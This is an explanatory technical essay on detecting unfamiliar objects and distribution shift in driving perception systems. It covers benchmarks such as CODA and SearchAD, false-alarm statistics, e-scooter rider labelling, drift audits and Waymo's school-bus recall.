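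The monitor did much worse on Cityscapes images with artificial fog, which remove that ambiguity. Its false-alarm rate was 84% for light fog with a visibility of about 600 metres, 45% at 300 metres and 7% at 150 metres. But light fog did little harm to the segmentation network, whose accuracy score was 75.8% at 600 metres and 68.5% at 150 metres, so the monitor was most sensitive to the fog that reduced accuracy most.

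A small object barely changes an outlier score averaged over the whole image. The average obstacle in the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track covers 0.1% of its image. If it raises the outlier score of its pixels from 0.1 to 0.9, the image's mean score rises from 0.1000 to 0.1008, a smaller change than a passing cloud might cause. A per-pixel monitor therefore suits outliers, while a whole-image monitor suits distribution shift, such as fog or a move to another country. An impaired camera needs its own checks, like those described for Tesla.

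### CODA, SearchAD and the search for rare images

Building a benchmark starts with finding the rare objects. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) started with three driving datasets, one of which contained a million scenes. Software grouped lidar points into objects, removed those in the background, and then removed everything that an existing detector recognised. This eliminated about 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057 of the million. With scenes from the two smaller datasets, *CODA* has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes.

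Standard detectors achieved an average recall of at most 12.8% on CODA, partly because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. More than 90% of its objects belong to classes that common driving datasets do not label, and the software had discarded objects that a good detector could already find. Most of the objects are traffic cones and barriers. The result shows that detectors miss objects they have no class for, but it is a poor estimate of how often they miss hazards in ordinary driving.

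*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combines 423,798 frames from eleven existing datasets, including Cityscapes, BDD100K, ACDC and EuroCity Persons. Human annotators inspected every frame for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer, firefighters and open car bonnets, rather than selecting promising scenes. They spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

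SearchAD tests whether software can find these images when an engineer describes a class in words or supplies five example pictures. The software ranks all the test images, and the score is the average precision, averaged over the 90 classes. The best method, NARADIO, scored 14.3% with words, and the best score with example pictures was 8.3%.

The search is still useful despite those low scores. NARADIO's recall averaged 17.9% when the number of results equalled the number of relevant images. At that rate, if 100 of the roughly 79,000 test images were relevant to a class, the first 100 results would contain about 18 of them, whereas 100 randomly chosen images would probably contain none. An engineer can use such results to find more training examples, but not to prove that the data contains no people on crutches.

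Rare types of pedestrian are among the hardest objects to find. The best average precision for SearchAD's group of unusual people, which includes construction workers and people with sticks or crutches, was 11.8%. This difficulty limits the check suggested earlier, in which a carmaker would count the training images that show reflective clothing.

SearchAD's 90 classes are rare in driving data but well known to people, and someone had to name each one. It therefore tests how well engineers can fill gaps they know about. It cannot reveal objects that nobody thought to look for, so engineers still need an outlier score to detect those.

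### What language models and open vocabularies changed

Open-vocabulary detectors can locate many objects that are absent from driving datasets because they learned from varied photographs and captions. A user can search for wheelchairs by typing "wheelchair", without collecting labelled examples. But on SearchAD, Grounding DINO, the best-known detector of this type, had an average precision of 5.3% overall and 0.6% for unusual people. It did relatively well on animals and small objects, partly because it uses high-resolution images.

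Embacher and colleagues found that longer descriptions made Grounding DINO worse, because it gave high scores to things that matched only part of the text. For example, "a person walking with hiking sticks" might match any person walking. NARADIO made related mistakes, returning ambulances in a search for medical staff and mistaking dirty windscreens for fog.

The two kinds of search also differ in speed. NARADIO is a vision-language model that converts images and text separately into lists of numbers, so engineers can convert a whole collection of images once and then compare each new query with the stored numbers. Grounding DINO combines the text with the image during detection, so each new query means repeating much of the calculation for every image. This matters less in a car because the list of words can stay the same, but the detector has to finish before the next image arrives.

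Some recent monitors pass suspicious pixels to a large general model that outlines the object or rejects the alarm. Mu and colleagues consider these monitors too slow for a car. Among the methods they list for the obstacle track, one such monitor, OoDDINO, had the lowest false-alarm rate at 0.05%, but LARAD, which uses a single network, was close at 0.07%.

Large pretrained models can run quickly. PixOOD uses DINOv2, the vision model that Lavoie and colleagues used to label images, to measure how unusual each patch of an image is. De Martino and colleagues raised its speed from about 4 to 75 images a second on the kind of computer installed in vehicles by moving all the calculations to the graphics processor and optimising them. They reached that speed with images reduced to 640 pixels across, but the average precision of 87.5% came from images 2,048 pixels across. On railway scenes at the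 smaller size, average precision was 39.5%.

Text can also help a monitor recognise what is familiar. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that matching image features to text raised average precision on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images from 46.0%, with an older method, to 69.5%. But other published figures put the older method at about 69% on the validation images, so the 46.0% and 69.5% may come from different images and the real gain may be small.

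Vision-language models also make "unfamiliar" harder to define. Kangaroos are absent from Cityscapes but surely appear in the web images used to train a vision-language model. The model may therefore recognise a kangaroo, even though the part of the system that predicts movement was not trained on any examples of how one crosses a road.

### Why almost every alarm is false

In the invented example for Tesla's monitor, false warnings outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one. Outliers are much rarer than poor visibility, so the ratio is far worse for them. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains an outlier, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those frames and in 5% of the others. In a million frames,

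- 100 contain an outlier, and the monitor catches 95 of them;
- 999,900 do not, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or 0.2%, are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames are 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01% with no loss of true alarms.

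This problem is hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain so many outliers. Every image in the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track has at least one, and anomalies cover 14% of the pixels. Average precision depends on that share, so the 96.6% would not hold on a road where almost every frame is ordinary.

Lidar measurements give a more realistic example. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested a monitor on 193.9 million lidar points, of which 87,499 belonged to unexpected objects. When the threshold was set to detect 95% of those points, the monitor also flagged 20.55 million ordinary points, so only 0.4% of the flagged points belonged to unexpected objects. The earlier method it built on had flagged 67.54 million ordinary points. Even with this improvement, each lidar scan had an average of about 10,500 wrongly flagged points and 42 correctly flagged ones.

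A detector can correctly flag an object as unusual even when it is harmless. SearchAD, for example, includes statues of elephants and lions, which are unusual in traffic but do not move into the road.

### Combining alarms over time

A car sees most objects in many successive frames, so the monitor can wait for repeated alarms. Suppose the 100 outlier frames in the example show five objects, each in view for two seconds, or 20 frames, and the monitor reports an object only after five alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, it would almost certainly report all five objects. The probability of five false alarms in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so a million frames would produce fewer than one false report on average.

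Real errors are not independent, because a manhole cover that looks odd in one frame looks odd in the next. At the other extreme, suppose every false alarm comes from something that stays in view for 20 frames and triggers the monitor each time. The 49,995 false alarms then come from about 2,500 things, all of which pass the test, so only five of 2,505 reports are real, which is again 0.2%. If one false alarm in ten is persistent and the rest are scattered, about 250 false reports remain, and 2% of all reports are real. The benefit of tracking therefore depends on how the false alarms cluster, which the single-frame false-alarm rate does not measure.

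A tracker can remove some persistent errors by checking their motion. An object on the road grows and moves down the image as the car approaches it, while dirt on the lens stays in place. This check does not help with manhole covers and shadows, which move through the image just as a real obstacle would. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, also describe using a disagreement between the detector and the tracker to raise an alarm. They note that this works only if enough of the results are correct to expose the wrong ones. Waiting for more images also delays the car's response. Five images take about half a second, in which a car at 108 km/h covers 15 metres.

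Correlated frames also make the monitor's measured performance less certain. A catch rate of 95% on 100 independent frames would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the frames show only five objects and the monitor misses one of them throughout, the rate drops to 80% or less. The Lost and Found test set has 1,203 frames but only 13 scenes, and the lidar scans that Zhang and colleagues used come from 19 drives. The formulas for unseen events in the previous section also require independent encounters, so engineers should count objects or drives instead of frames.

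### Slowing down, stopping, asking or saving the frame

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Under the rule from the section on thresholds, if an alarm has probability p of being real, responding is worthwhile when missing an outlier is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as responding to a false alarm. For p = 0.2%, missing an outlier must be about 500 times as bad.

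Saving the frame for labelling easily meets this standard. At one minute per image, people would need about 16,700 hours to inspect a million frames, but only about 830 to inspect the 50,090 with alarms, which would include 95 of the 100 outliers. A monitor that is useless for braking can thus save 95% of the labelling work. Li and colleagues saved work in much the same way when their software removed nine tenths of the scenes before anyone looked at them. But a saved frame helps only future versions of the detector, so it doesn't protect the person in the road when the frame is captured.

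Slowing down causes little disruption if it happens rarely, and it gives the sensors more time to identify the object. With an alarm every two seconds, however, the car would never return to normal speed. It would make more sense to slow down only for repeated alarms on the road ahead, and to brake harder as the object gets closer without becoming clearer. Stopping is much riskier, since a car behind may hit the stationary one. Stopping also doesn't always keep people safe, because the car may move again to find a better place to stop, as the Cruise taxi did.

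Asking a person works if the alarms are few and the car has time. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, when a monitor raises an alert, a car that relies on a driver as a fallback can hand back control, and a car without one can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. A driver who has been looking elsewhere needs several seconds to react. A remote operator could not answer 1,800 alarms an hour from one car, but could answer the nine an hour that remain in the example with partly persistent errors. The car would still have to slow down while it waited.

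### What counts as a corner case

Engineers often call rare and difficult situations corner cases, and usually define them by example, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues argue that such lists are subjective and do not reflect what a particular model has learned. One published scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. Lost and Found similarly counted children as anomalies, even though the Cityscapes images that researchers use to train their networks include children.

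They propose a statistical definition instead. If P_D is the distribution of the training data, an input x with correct label y is a corner case when

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

One definition of corner cases covers two types. In a semantic corner case, part of the image shows an unknown object, while the image as a whole looks normal. In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks different, as in fog, but the labels are familiar. Semantic cases correspond roughly to outliers, and covariate cases to distribution shift. Under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough examples of it, so the list of corner cases changes with each version of the model.

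The definition is hard to apply because any exact image of a million pixels has a probability close to zero. Engineers have to estimate the probability of the image's features, and the result depends on which features they choose and where they set the limit. The formula also doesn't include danger. A sculpture on a roundabout may be rarer in the data than a child between parked cars, but the child matters far more. Schmidt and colleagues accept that some risky situations are well represented in the data and require more careful driving rather than better perception.

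Engineers therefore need scenarios to describe what could cause harm, and statistics to determine whether the training data covers it. Li and colleagues applied both ideas when they chose objects for the CODA dataset. Each object had to block the car's path, or be about to, and had to be either new to common driving datasets or an unusual example of a known class.

P_D(x, y) is also close to zero when an image and its label are each common but have never occurred together because the correct answer has changed. This case falls into neither of the two types. None of the monitors described here would raise an alarm, because they examine only the image or the network's response to it.

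## Electric scooters and stopped school buses, where the correct answer changes

The correct answer can change even when the image looks ordinary. A person standing on an electric scooter looks like a pedestrian but moves more like a cyclist, and some datasets label the rider "person" while others use a separate class. Cars may pass a school bus in ordinary traffic but must stop for it once its red lights flash and its stop arm swings out. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025, and NHTSA reports that most of the incidents it identified occurred after the company had updated the software.

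### Riders whom detectors label as pedestrians

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) dates the boom in scooter rental to 2018. The Caltech, KITTI and CityPersons images predate the boom. Waymo's newer open driving dataset has 2D labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but no class for scooter riders.

Apurv and colleagues built a system that works in two steps. First, YOLOv3, a detector trained on everyday photographs, finds people and draws a box around each one. The system then triples the width of each box and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height to include any scooter, and a second network decides whether the person is riding one. To train the second network, Apurv and colleagues drove a car with six cameras and recorded its encounters with riders. They kept 12 encounters from a separate day for testing.

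The second network was correct on about 91% of test images already cropped around a person. The full system did worse on 276 uncropped street images, which showed 171 riders and 985 pedestrians. The table gives the results for the riders under two label rules.

| Label rule | System | Riders labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Riders count as people | YOLOv3 alone | 140 (82%) |
| Riders are a separate class | YOLOv3 alone | 0 |
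| Riders are a separate class | YOLOv3 and the second network | 127 (74%) |

The difference between the first two rows is a pure concept change, because the images, the network and its boxes are identical and only the correct label differs. YOLOv3 found 63% of the pedestrians, so riders were not especially hard for it to detect, though many of the pedestrians may have been farther away. Of the 44 riders the full system missed, it labelled 13 as pedestrians, and YOLOv3 had drawn no box around the other 31.

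As in Tempe, the label affects how the software predicts the person will move. Suppose a person appears from behind a van, 12 metres from the car's path. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second would reach the path in 8 seconds, but a scooter rider at 25 km/h would take only 1.7. Until the tracker has measured the person's speed, the prediction depends mostly on the label.

Parked vehicles often hide the scooter itself. For *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) collected 1,130 images of riders, pedestrians and cyclists, with between 0 and 99% of each person hidden. An earlier system by Apurv and colleagues was right in 43.9% of cases. Always answering "not a scooter rider" would have been right in 52%, so the system's errors probably include people whom its first step failed to detect.

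Gilroy and colleagues raised the score to 59.9% with the same training images. Their system assumes a person is partly hidden if the box around them is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, and extends that box further down to look for a scooter. They also replaced both networks. A better second network alone raised the score only to 46.0%, so most of the gain came from the new person detector and the new way of extending boxes.

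Later datasets have more examples. *Detection of Micromobility Vehicles in Urban Traffic Videos* (2024) labels scooters, bicycles and skateboards in 105 videos from the web. In *MicroVision* (2026), Rasch and Pai labelled 5,091 scooter riders and 17,032 pedestrians in images they recorded in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a full year while walking, cycling and riding a scooter. Their best detector had an average precision of 0.889 for scooter riders and 0.629 for pedestrians, on the strict measure that averages over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

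Riders may have scored higher than pedestrians partly because many of the pedestrians were small figures in the background. The best score for small riders was 0.574. Rasch and Pai kept whole scenes together when they split the images for training and testing, so near-copies did not inflate the results. But the test images came from the same city and camera as the training images and were mostly taken by day and in good weather, so the scores do not measure how well the detector would work elsewhere. Still, an ordinary detector can learn to recognise scooter riders from a few thousand examples, so they need not remain outliers.

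### A new kind of image or a new label

The spread of scooters changed both p(x) and p(y|x). Riders became more common on the street, which changed p(x). A detector that labels everyone "person" may cope with that, as YOLOv3 mostly did. The change in p(y|x) came when researchers decided that riders needed their own label. Training on more images with the old labels would not teach a detector to tell riders from pedestrians.

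A correct label can also change without anyone changing a rule. Suppose a parked car hides everything below a person's waist. If one such person in 1,000 was riding a scooter in 2015 and one in ten is today, the same pixels are now a hundred times as likely to show a rider. A detector trained in 2015 would greatly underestimate the chance that the person is riding.

A new rule may change the shape of the box as well as its label. Rasch and Pai draw one box around the rider and the scooter together. Seen from the side, a rider might be 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, and the combined box 1.1 metres wide and 1.85 metres tall. A perfect box around the person alone would cover 42% of the combined one. As with CSP's fixed box shape, the scoring program would count a miss and a false alarm, even if it accepted "person" as the correct label. An engineer who saw only the higher miss rate might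 wrongly conclude that the detector could no longer find riders.

### What drift monitoring can detect

Engineers often watch a deployed model for drift, a gradual change in its inputs or its accuracy. The easiest method is to compare unlabelled data from two periods. Suppose 60% of a detector's boxes scored above 0.8 last year, 25% scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and 15% scored lower. This year the shares are 50%, 28% and 22%. The two years are 0.10 apart by the measure from the first section. With 2,000 independent boxes from each year, chance would rarely produce even half that difference.

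The result shows that something has changed, but not what. Scooters could lower the scores, but so could winter coats or a new camera. The detector may also still be finding everyone, despite the lower scores. As with calibration, the check leaves out people the detector missed, because without a box they have no score.

A monitor that uses only images cannot detect a change in p(y|x) alone. Anything it computes from an image, such as a score, a feature or a count of boxes, is a function s(x), and the distribution of s(x) depends only on p(x). If p(x) stays the same, so does that distribution, however the labels have changed. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks when nothing has changed will therefore still raise an alarm in 5% of weeks after a concept change.

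The mix of images and the correct labels often change together. A monitor might detect that more people in the images are standing on narrow boards with handlebars, and an engineer who looked at those images might realise that the label rules need revising. The monitor detects only the change in the images, so people have to decide whether riders should have their own class.

### An audit with fresh labels

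To measure a change in the miss rate, someone has to label new images. How many depends on the size of the change that the engineers want to detect. Suppose the miss rate was 10% last year and they want to notice a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of labelled people needed in each period is approximately

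n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

With 680 people in each period, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The audit raises an alarm if the measured rise exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points. If the true rise is 5 points, the audit raises an alarm about four times in five. To detect a smaller rise, from 10% to 12.5%, the formula gives about 2,500 labeled people in each period.

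The formula assumes that the detector's results for different people are independent. If the detector tends to miss people in the same scene together, the audit needs a sample 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where m is the number of people per scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the audit needs about 1,230 people in each period.

Rare groups are harder to measure. If 2% of the people in the images ride scooters, a random sample of 680 contains about 14 riders, far too few to show that the detector has become worse at finding them. To get 680 riders, annotators would have to check about 34,000 people. Engineers can instead sample more heavily where riders are common, such as cycle paths, and weight the results to correct for this. Selecting images by the detector's own output would leave out the riders it misses.

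The annotators must also search the whole image instead of only checking the detector's boxes. Rasch and Pai saved time by having a model suggest boxes, which three annotators then corrected. But annotators who see the suggested boxes first may overlook the same distant rider that the model missed. For an audit, it is safer to have people label at least part of the sample without suggestions.

Annotators also disagree about the correct label. When the three annotators labelled 258 images independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.94 for scooter riders, 0.81 for pedestrians and 0.73 for parked scooters. If one audit uses stricter annotators than the last, the miss rate can change even though the detector has not. Engineers can check for this by having this year's annotators relabel some of last year's images without seeing the old labels. If the new labels consistently differ from the old ones, the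 labelling has changed, and the engineers can then compare the detector's results under one set of labels.

### Changing the rule and retraining the detector

Before retraining a detector under a new rule, engineers need to write the rule down. In *MicroVision*, someone waiting at a traffic light on a scooter is still a rider, but a person pushing a bicycle gets two labels, one for a pedestrian and one for the bicycle. Under this rule, the woman in Tempe would have been a pedestrian throughout. Even with the rule written down, one detector correctly labelled people pushing bicycles as pedestrians but sometimes added a second box for a cyclist. Rasch and Pai also left out mopeds and large cargo bikes, so the rule may need another revision if those become common.

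If annotators record which version of the rule they followed for each label, engineers can tell which labels are out of date. Recording more detail than the current detector needs also helps, because a short program can merge "pedestrian" and "scooter rider" into "person", but splitting "person" into the two classes requires looking at every image again.

Mixing labels from two versions of the labelling rules can spoil training. Suppose scooter riders are labelled "person" in 300 old images, and similar riders are labelled "scooter rider" in 100 new ones. A network that fits these labels as well as possible will give a typical rider a 25% probability of being a scooter rider and will normally choose "person". Collecting more new images would slowly help, but relabelling the 300 old ones would remove the contradiction.

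Training only on the new images creates the opposite risk, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on scooter riders, without accounting for errors on children or people in fog. The network can therefore lose abilities that the new images do not require, much as GLIP did worse on everyday photographs after training on driving images. The usual precaution is to keep a sample of old images in the training data.

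Another precaution is to leave part of the system unchanged. Apurv and colleagues did not retrain YOLOv3, so it found pedestrians as well as before. They first trained only the second network's final layer, which has 1,281 adjustable values, and then the top 54 of its 154 layers. The full system mislabelled only 6 of the 622 pedestrians that YOLOv3 found. But the unchanged detector also kept its old weaknesses, which is why it drew no box around 31 riders.

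Before releasing the retrained detector, engineers can run regression tests to check that it still handles the cases the old version handled. An average score is not enough. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 people and the new one misses 90. The new version might find 40 people whom the old one missed, and miss 30 whom the old one found. The net gain of 10 has a standard error of √(40 + 30) ≈ 8, so it could be due to chance. The 30 new misses deserve more attention than the average because they may have something in common. If most of them are children, the engineers should not release the new version.

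### How Waymo's taxis passed stopped buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses apparently began when an update introduced a new error. The first incident to attract wide attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a taxi without a safety operator came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

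In Austin, Texas, cameras on the school district's buses recorded more cases. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 since the start of the school year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version with the error |
| 22 September | A taxi passes a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
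| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair on all affected taxis |
| 20 November | The Austin district counts 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin district counts 24 violations |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

The November query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA writes that most of the incidents it identified in its first inquiry occurred after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the repair. The agency is investigating whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the repair failed.

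Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA's statement and Waymo's can both be true, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. Outsiders cannot check this because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

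### Recognition, driving rules and remote staff

Waymo explains the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a taxi was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the taxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove it on to clear the way. The repair prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way when a bus has flashing lights or an extended arm.

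According to this account, the taxis had recognised that they should yield to the bus, but the system made errors in prediction and in prioritising two driving rules. It is reasonable for a taxi to move if it is blocking a bus that is ready to leave, and to wait if children are getting on or off. Koopman cited the school buses as an example of training that failed, but the recall report describes a conflict between rules.

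That explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo attributed 12 citations to this error, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations, or may have had other causes. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director says that some taxis did not stop before approaching a bus. Those taxis may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, though his description does not establish that.

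FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was at least checking whether its software recognised the lights.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a later incident in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. A taxi coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

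The November 2025 repair could not have prevented this, because it changed how the taxi prioritized driving rules, and here the taxi was following the assistant's answer. The report does not explain why the taxi had to ask or why the assistant answered wrongly, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Even rare mistakes by remote staff add up in a large fleet. If a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, its taxis request help at one in 20, and remote staff give one wrong answer in 100, the fleet will get one wrong answer a week on average. The software could reduce the risk by not relying on a "No" alone while the taxi's cameras still detect a stop arm, or by asking a second person. Either would sometimes leave a taxi waiting longer than necessary.

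None of this proves a concept change in the strict sense. A bus loading children looks different from one driving along, because its flashing lights and stop arm are visible, and the correct response to each stayed the same throughout 2025. The August release changed the software's response. The concept would change if a state altered its law, or if a taxi moved to a state with a different law, since states differ on whether drivers across a central divider must stop. NHTSA has asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varies by location.

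### What would show that the repair works

The rate of incidents is a better measure of the repair than their number, because the period after the repair is much longer than the period before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet illegally passed 20 stopped buses in the nine weeks before a repair and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. If the fleet also grew, the rate per stopped bus encountered fell even more. The 30 later incidents would still show that the repair had not removed every cause.

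The early figures from Austin are too small to establish whether the problem was easing. The district counted 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and five more by mid-January, a period with roughly five school weeks excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, five weeks would bring about 7.5 violations, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The slower pace was therefore only weak evidence of improvement, and the five new violations strongly suggested that the problem remained.

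A proper comparison needs the number of times the taxis met a stopped bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), said its taxis safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" in the United States, but he did not say how many of those buses had their stop arms out. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks how often each taxi has encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what criteria the remote staff use.

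With such figures, one could also estimate an upper limit on the violation rate from the absence of citations since March. Suppose taxis met 2,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks, or 40,000 in total. If none of these encounters involved a violation, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 13,000. But a citation requires a witness or a camera. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while other districts may have few. If cameras covered only a quarter of the encounters, the upper limit would be about one in 3,300.

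The same figures would allow a fair comparison with human drivers. Human drivers pass stopped school buses in Austin a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, compared with Waymo's 24 violations, but they also meet far more buses. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed its recent software updates were enough to improve safety.

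Staged tests can help engineers find a cause, but a short test can easily miss a rare failure. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park, where the company tested two taxis for four hours. The transport director said two or three more violations followed. If a taxi failed once in 1,000 encounters, a test with 100 encounters would have a 90% chance of showing no failure. A car park also lacks some road conditions that may have contributed to the failures, such as other drivers passing the bus.

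A better set of regression tests would start from the recorded incidents and vary them. Engineers could simulate the same bus with its lights on and off, its arm extended and retracted, and the taxi approaching from ahead, behind and a side street. They could add other cars that pass illegally and a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. Waymo could run these tests on every later release, since the August update was meant to change predictions but also changed how the taxis behaved around school buses.

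While the evidence is uncertain, a company can also restrict where or when its cars drive. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its taxis would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to NHTSA, the company did restrict motorway driving in a later recall, while it developed a repair for taxis that might enter closed motorway construction zones.

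The tests also need to check for taxis that wait too long. A taxi that stopped for a school bus and never moved again would commit no violations, but it would block the road and perhaps the bus. Engineers therefore need to measure whether a taxi waits until the arm retracts and the lights go out, and how long it takes to move after that.
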